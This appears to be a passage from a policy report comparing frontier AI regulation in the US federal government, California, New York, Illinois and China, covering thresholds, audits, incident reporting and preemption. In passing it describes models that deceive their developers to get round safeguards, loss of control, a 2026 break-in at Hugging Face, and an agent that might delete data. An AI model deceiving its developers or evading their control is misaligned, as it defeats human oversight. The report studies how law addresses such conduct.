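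The same applies to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The press calls Clayton the "AI czar", an informal title. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in the technology industry, as AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes.

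The group coordinates, reviews and recommends. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group will examine how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and how they could respond better, including with their existing powers. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on the federal role in overseeing AI. Clayton's main concern is that "the risk of not being first is high," as he told the Wall Street Journal, and he argued that being first would leave the country better able to deal with the other risks.

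### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal for binding rules is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They began in June 2026 with a 269-page draft on many aspects of AI. That draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They then split the draft so that different committees could work on the parts, and introduced the rules for frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July.

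The bill starts from Biden's figure of 10^26 operations and adds tests of revenue and spending, measured over the previous 36 months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each including the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
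| Large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The bill counts operations from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training run, which avoids one common weakness of compute thresholds. It does not avoid another, which is that an efficient model could become dangerous below the threshold. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a model individually.

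The revenue tests also leave a gap. A laboratory with billions in funding but no product and no wealthy affiliate could earn less than $50 million in three years. It would not be required to have a framework or an audit, even if it were using its models to build better models.

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination and harm to democratic processes, which the EU counts among systemic risks.

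The bill would require two outside checks. A yearly audit would determine whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also have to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is vague, and people will disagree about how to weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of disaster. But this second check would take the final judgement of adequacy away from the developer, whereas the EU's Code lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

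These verifiers would report at least every six months. The company would hire its own verifiers, but the government could revoke their licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report to Congress each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that stay inside a laboratory. It would extend the verifiers' work to internal use and require large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months.

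A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get round safeguards in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The bill's list of definitions doesn't cover "loss of control", and published definitions vary widely. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have to count as loss of control to be reportable, since nothing suggests harm on the scale of a catastrophe. In August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed to add language on containing models because of that incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add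 AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, ten times the maximum for breaches of the reporting and verification duties. A wilful breach would also be a crime.

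The bill would also limit the government as well as the companies, because this procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and the government had relied on that kind of risk to justify its directive against Mythos and Fable, the directive would have needed a stated basis, an end date and conditions for lifting it. An export control issued on other national security grounds might not have had to meet these requirements.

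In exchange for the new duties, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on the same matters. That is now the main point of conflict. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach a floor vote in December. By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

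### After the midterm elections

Trahan had less need of Republican partners by then, because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. As of 1 December they held at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so someone will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act unless it becomes law in the last weeks of this session.

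The Democrats can pass a bill through the House on their own. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to prevent a vote by prolonging debate), so they would need four Republicans. The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Based on the December figures, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach those totals. In practice, a frontier AI law before 2029 needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

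Trump might sign a national AI law. The March framework recommended that Congress pass one, and the Accord states that its terms might one day become one. But the framework's main recommendation was to override state laws, and Trahan's rewrite would leave the stricter ones in force. Trump would therefore probably find the original bill easier to sign, while the rewrite should appeal more to the incoming majority. A November briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), identifies opportunities for bipartisan legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

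The same briefing describes several rival bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. If the House spends its time on bills that Trump is almost certain to veto, the voluntary arrangements will continue.

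Congress can also investigate without the president's agreement. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised subpoenas, legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. From January, a company may therefore have to answer a congressional committee's questions about an incident that no federal AI law required it to report.

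## What do American states require?

Three American states have laws specifically for frontier developers. California passed the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three require a large developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document, follow it, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. No developer needs a state's approval of a model's safety before releasing it. The California legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024 that never became law, and its failure shaped the later laws.

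### S.B. 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote S.B. 1047. According to CSIS, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions (existing models retrained on specialised data) above 10^25 FLOP and $10 million.

The bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut a model down completely, along with its copies and modified versions. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and outside auditors would also have had duties. These requirements went well beyond the EU's AI Act. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and EU legislators never considered requiring developers to be able to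 shut models down.

Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, publicly supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic criticised early drafts, but after the legislature amended the bill, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it wasn't certain.

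Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not dispute that AI could do serious harm. He also commissioned a group of experts to write what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party testing.

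### What S.B. 53 kept and dropped

Wiener's next attempt, S.B. 53, passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the written safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties for computing clusters and the separate tier for fine-tuned models. It also extended the normal deadline for reporting an incident from 72 hours to 15 days.

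The new law, S.B. 53, is more explicit about very advanced AI than the old bill, S.B. 1047, in that it lists loss of control as a risk. CSIS notes that it was the first American state bill to do so. S.B. 1047 did not list this risk, though it had the stronger remedy for it, a shutdown.

S.B. 53 doesn't really address Newsom's stated objection. Like the bill he vetoed, it applies only to very large models, and most of its duties apply only to companies with large revenues. An early draft would have let the state's attorney general propose extending the law to developers with fewer resources, but the legislature dropped that clause. The text of the law, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), acknowledges only that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Newsom could reply that a law about disclosure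 creates less false security than one that promises to prevent disasters. Still, the biggest difference between the two bills is how much they required of companies.

### What the three laws have in common

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (S.B. 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a single regulatory template, and long passages in their text are identical.

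Each law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic information about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore avoid most of the duties, as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

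Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are covered. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. It therefore concluded that S.B. 53 would in practice cover two companies. That count is probably too low, since all three models date from 2025 and developers often don't disclose how much computation they use. CNHI, a newspaper group, named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Illinois bill would cover.

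All three laws define "catastrophic risk" much as the FRONTIER Act does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, evading control, and acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. Before or at release, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for the model. None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The framework is binding because another clause makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework. Promises that were voluntary in 2024 are therefore now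 enforceable, though a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

The framework must also cover risks from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to any other schedule. The state laws, like the FRONTIER Act, therefore cover models used only internally more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. The summaries are confidential, so the public won't be able to judge their quality.

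Incident reporting requirements are narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. By that wording, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was not a reportable loss of control, because nobody was hurt. It could still qualify under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the exclusion might not apply here because OpenAI's tests were about hacking.

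### Where they differ

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
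| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

The fines are small for companies of this size. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million.

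New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar rule. The requirement resembles a licence, but the company only has to identify itself, its main owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the programme's costs. New York's new office can write further rules, so the state's requirements may become more demanding without another vote.

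Nobody can yet say how well incident reporting works. California's first public summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

### How the audit requirement survived in Illinois

S.B. 53 had no audit requirement when Wiener introduced it. The legislature added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, even though Newsom's experts had recommended outside scrutiny. The final law requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each model, but it doesn't require the developer to involve any. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it joined the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 in September, shortly before it passed.

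New York's bill also began with an audit requirement. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced most of the bill's text with California's and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

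Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was dropped. CSIS reports that it faced fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. *From Transparency to Oversight*, an analysis by the law firm Kilpatrick written between the two signings, found it still in the December version. Both are right if CSIS means the text signed in March, which does not require an audit.

The accounts agree more on why the law became weaker. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Hochul presented the result as a benchmark shared with California while the federal government lagged behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the law when she signed it and also called for a federal one.

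In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic started on opposite sides of a dispute over who should be liable for catastrophes that AI causes, as Munis (2026) reported in April in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. OpenAI backed S.B. 3444. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would have met the bill's main condition by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making an agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed in California. Experts told Fortune that the bill was markedly weak on corporate liability and unlikely to pass.

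By the end of May, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed S.B. 315, including its audit requirement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the legislature's "thoughtful framework" in a statement quoted in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said the bill would set a baseline for every leading developer, and the company claimed to have been the first lab to support it. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about their positions, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

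The trade groups NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress lists Google among its partners, but that doesn't establish Google's view of the bill. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice called the audit requirement "critically flawed" and argued that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". The California and New York laws also use that phrase, but it matters more where an outside auditor has to apply it. After the bill passed, CCIA asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it, citing the audit requirement.

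The Illinois Senate approved the bill by 52 to 5, and the House approved it unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the Daily Herald, he said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass something similar, but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer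 must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

The audit covers only the part of the law on frameworks, risk summaries and truthful statements, not the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate part. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require that judgment for the very largest developers.

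### The dispute over preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law, and the technology industry has sought this for AI since at least 2025. That year the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the aim was to replace 50 conflicting standards with a "minimally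 burdensome national standard".

Kilpatrick notes that the order does not itself cancel any state law. An agency would have to take further action, or a court would have to find that a state law interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with federal policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois acted seven months later. Connecticut also passed a broad AI law in 2026 over CCIA's objections. The law's provisions on frontier AI are narrower. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises them as internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

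Much of the argument in Congress is now about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from going further than the federal rule, and a floor lets them. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours but no audit, California's 15-day deadline would stop mattering either way. Illinois could keep its audit requirement under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling.

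The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but its own duties were heavier than those in the three state laws. Developers might therefore have faced stricter rules after preemption than before. States would mainly have lost the power to fill gaps in the federal law. Lori Trahan's November 2026 rewrite changes the preemption clause so that federal rules are a minimum that states can exceed.

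The industry's main argument for a ceiling is that complying with many different laws is expensive. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It is also poor evidence about frontier laws, because the same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on all kinds of subjects, whereas the three frontier laws largely repeat one another. CNHI reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois to follow the other two states to create a "de facto" national standard.

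The states have tried to limit conflict with any future federal law. All three let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has formally recognised. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable audits. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating catastrophic risks from frontier developers, so both seem to favour uniform rules within their borders.

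### The same warnings and different laws

California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors, and their legislators dealt with the same AI labs under the same federal government. Their laws also define catastrophic risk in the same words, so stated beliefs about the danger can't explain why Illinois requires an audit and the other two states don't. But copied definitions are weak evidence of what legislators privately think, and Illinois legislators may have been more worried than their law suggests.

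Timing is one possible explanation. Illinois voted a few weeks after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, whereas California had finished its law and New York had agreed its amendments before then. Illinois also had a template that companies already accepted, so its legislators could concentrate on the one large addition. And the two laboratories that said the most about the bill supported it. Each of these probably helped, but three laws that borrow from one another are too few to show how much each mattered.

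CSIS finds that the most demanding versions of the state bills failed, and that the versions that became law mostly require what leading developers already did. The California and New York legislatures acknowledge this in the laws' findings, which describe publishing safety frameworks as an existing industry practice that not every company follows consistently.

The largest difference is between two bills from the same state, California. Wiener wrote both, and Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second only a year later. Warnings about advanced AI did not become milder in that year, and the new law mentions loss of control, which the vetoed bill did not. But it has no shutdown requirement, and companies have to do far less.

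## What does China require?

A company in China must pass a security assessment and register its model with the government before offering it to the public. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require a frontier model to pass an official review before release. But the Chinese assessment mostly covers the content a model produces. China's documents on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control are mostly guidance, which companies can legally ignore.

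China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, has repeatedly indicated that one is being drafted, but the national legislature had not passed any law intended to regulate AI by mid-2026, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Ministries and standards bodies have instead issued narrower rules.

### How a model reaches the public

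China's most important rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of August 2023, which are binding and come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They require public services to register if they have "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that they could influence what people think or help them organise. The requirement doesn't depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, so a modest chatbot may need to register while a far more capable model that its developer never offers to the public does not.

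For a developer, the process looks roughly like this:

1. It prepares documents showing that its training data complies with the rules, that its staff followed the rules for labelling that data, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service.
2. It tests the model against 31 security risks, which a national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, lists in detail.
3. It goes through the security assessment and registers the model with the regulator.
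4. After release, it monitors the service and responds quickly to problems. Since September 2025 it has also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

The registration is close to a licence, because the developer has to pass the assessment first, although the Chinese term for it, *bei'an*, literally means putting something on record. The system is in regular use. The business news site Yicai carried notices of three newly registered services in Shanghai in June 2026, two in Beijing in July and two more in Shanghai in September.

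The 2025 standard's legal status is less clear than the Measures'. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but Zhang and colleagues describe its documents and tests as steps a provider must pass, probably because the standard supplies the concrete criteria the binding Measures lack. A company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

### What the binding rules protect against

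The Measures require a provider to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The first requirement is a form of information control, as is the test for who must register. The others are closer to consumer protection and civil rights, and resemble European legislators' concerns.

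None of these requirements is about catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They cite an Asia Society analysis which found that the government implicitly gives control of information the highest priority among risks. A content test might prevent some dangerous answers, but it doesn't measure whether a model could evade its developer's controls or help a novice make a biological weapon.

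In a February 2024 draft of the security requirements, the standards committee told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard doesn't require providers to test for these capabilities before release. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding such tests and see the draft as a precedent.

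The Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they also don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The AI Act has the same gap, but the three American state laws do not.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, are also binding. They cover chatbots that imitate a person and keep the user company. They mainly address effects on users, such as emotional dependence, which even chatbots far less capable than frontier models can cause.

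### The documents that do address severe risk

Chinese authorities have written a good deal about severe AI risks since 2024, but very little of it creates duties for developers.

| Document | Date | What it contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, revised September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, among many other risks | Non-binding guidance |
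| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | AI security incidents, on a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases | Official plan for public authorities |
| Emergency Response Guidelines for generative AI services | Draft December 2024, issued September 2025 | Ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and steps for responding | Non-binding guidance |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | October 2025 | General language on monitoring, assessing and overseeing AI risks | Binding law, but without a specific test for frontier models |

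The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and those to society. It also proposes grading them by the setting in which people use a system, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. The 2025 revision added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle and called for more consensus on dealing with that risk jointly.

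The Framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. One is the usual sense, an AI system that escapes human control. The other appears in the revision, which warns about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". That passage is about people obtaining dangerous knowledge from a model, which could happen while the model did exactly what its user asked. Counting how often Chinese documents mention loss of control would therefore overstate official concern about rogue AI.

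Xi Jinping signalled support for emergency planning at a Politburo study session in April 2025, when he called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the National Emergency Response Plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes on the scale of a natural disaster. They may be right, but the plan's listing of AI security is weak evidence for it. The same list includes network data security, and *anquan*, the Chinese word translated as "security", can also mean safety, so the officials who drafted the list may have been thinking of data leaks and cyberattacks.

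The Emergency Response Guidelines are more practical. They follow the four phases that China already uses for floods and epidemics: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A provider should invest in preparation, monitor the model's inputs and outputs automatically in real time, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review its response afterwards. The guidelines cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

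Guidance of this kind can become binding later. Zhang and colleagues cite research describing a pattern in which Chinese regulators begin with soft law and then combine it with hard law. The Framework may therefore preview future duties, but a concern can also appear in an early text without becoming a required test, as happened with the February 2024 draft.

In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry carried a warning about unauthorised operations and malicious takeover. Regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. They didn't need a frontier AI law because the state could limit what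 its own organisations used. Such limits reduce exposure quickly but don't govern how developers build or test agents.

### What Chinese companies have promised and published

Companies have filled some of the gap with voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with adversarial tests. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the risks of misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

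The most detailed Chinese safety framework also dates from July 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise, as a model for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. One that crosses a red line may face limits on release or further development. The thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and the framework names benchmarks to run for biology.

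Few companies have published anything comparable. Zhang and colleagues report three gaps:

- MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, and none of the three had done so by December 2025.
- Only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published results of risk evaluations.
- DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, but it hasn't disclosed the results.

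All three Chinese signatories missed the Seoul commitment to publish a framework, as did five of the 17 companies from elsewhere that had signed by then. Three companies are a very small sample, but a separate comparison of more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents shows a similar difference. It found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it.

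Zhang and colleagues propose that China let developers register a model only if they have written a safety policy and tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which companies have mostly not done voluntarily. The policy would have to identify several capability thresholds beyond the current model's level and state what the developer would do on reaching each one. The registration system already exists, so the administrative change would be small, but the reform would greatly broaden the system's purpose from screening content to screening for catastrophic risk as well. Because they are arguing for this reform, Zhang and colleagues have some reason to present existing Chinese documents as groundwork for it. They acknowledge the weaknesses of safety policies, which depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word.

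### Is China trying to build AGI?

Many American politicians and executives say that China is racing the United States to AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race is real but is between American companies.

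They say that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority or target, and that most of the state's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. They also say that government plans focus on getting firms to use AI, as part of a shift away from low-cost exports, and they see no sign of a huge state project to build AGI.

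Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the Western frontier's performance during 2024. China's leadership then expanded its support for adoption through the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread the technology through the economy. This is especially useful evidence of its priorities, because if it had wanted AGI above all, that would have been a natural time to concentrate money and computing power on a few laboratories instead.

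Some evidence supports the other reading. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and the Politburo didn't say which it meant. Some Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, openly say that AGI is their goal. Public support for computing power and data helps companies that want to build AGI as well as those that want to automate factories. A secret military programme, if there were one, would not appear in the documents that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rely on.

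The two readings are partly about different questions, since a government can aim at adoption while its companies aim at AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have the better case on the government's stated priorities. But they wrote before Anthropic's Mythos and the agent break-ins of 2026, either of which could have changed the Chinese government's views, and their article also argues for cooperation with China. The race story also has supporters who stand to gain from it. According to The Wire China, American companies have used it to argue for more energy infrastructure, fewer state rules and access to copyrighted data.

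China's rules don't show whether beliefs about AGI shaped them, because a government that cares about public opinion would want to check chatbots before release even if it expected AGI in thirty years rather than three. A law professor whom Zhang and colleagues cite sees another pressure on the rules in the Chinese state's simultaneous roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI.

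### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 their trade negotiators discussed the subject again, alongside tariffs. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York on 20 September for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China National Radio reported that China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism.

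Xi's visit to Washington ended that Friday, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The two versions include substantially the same terms, a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

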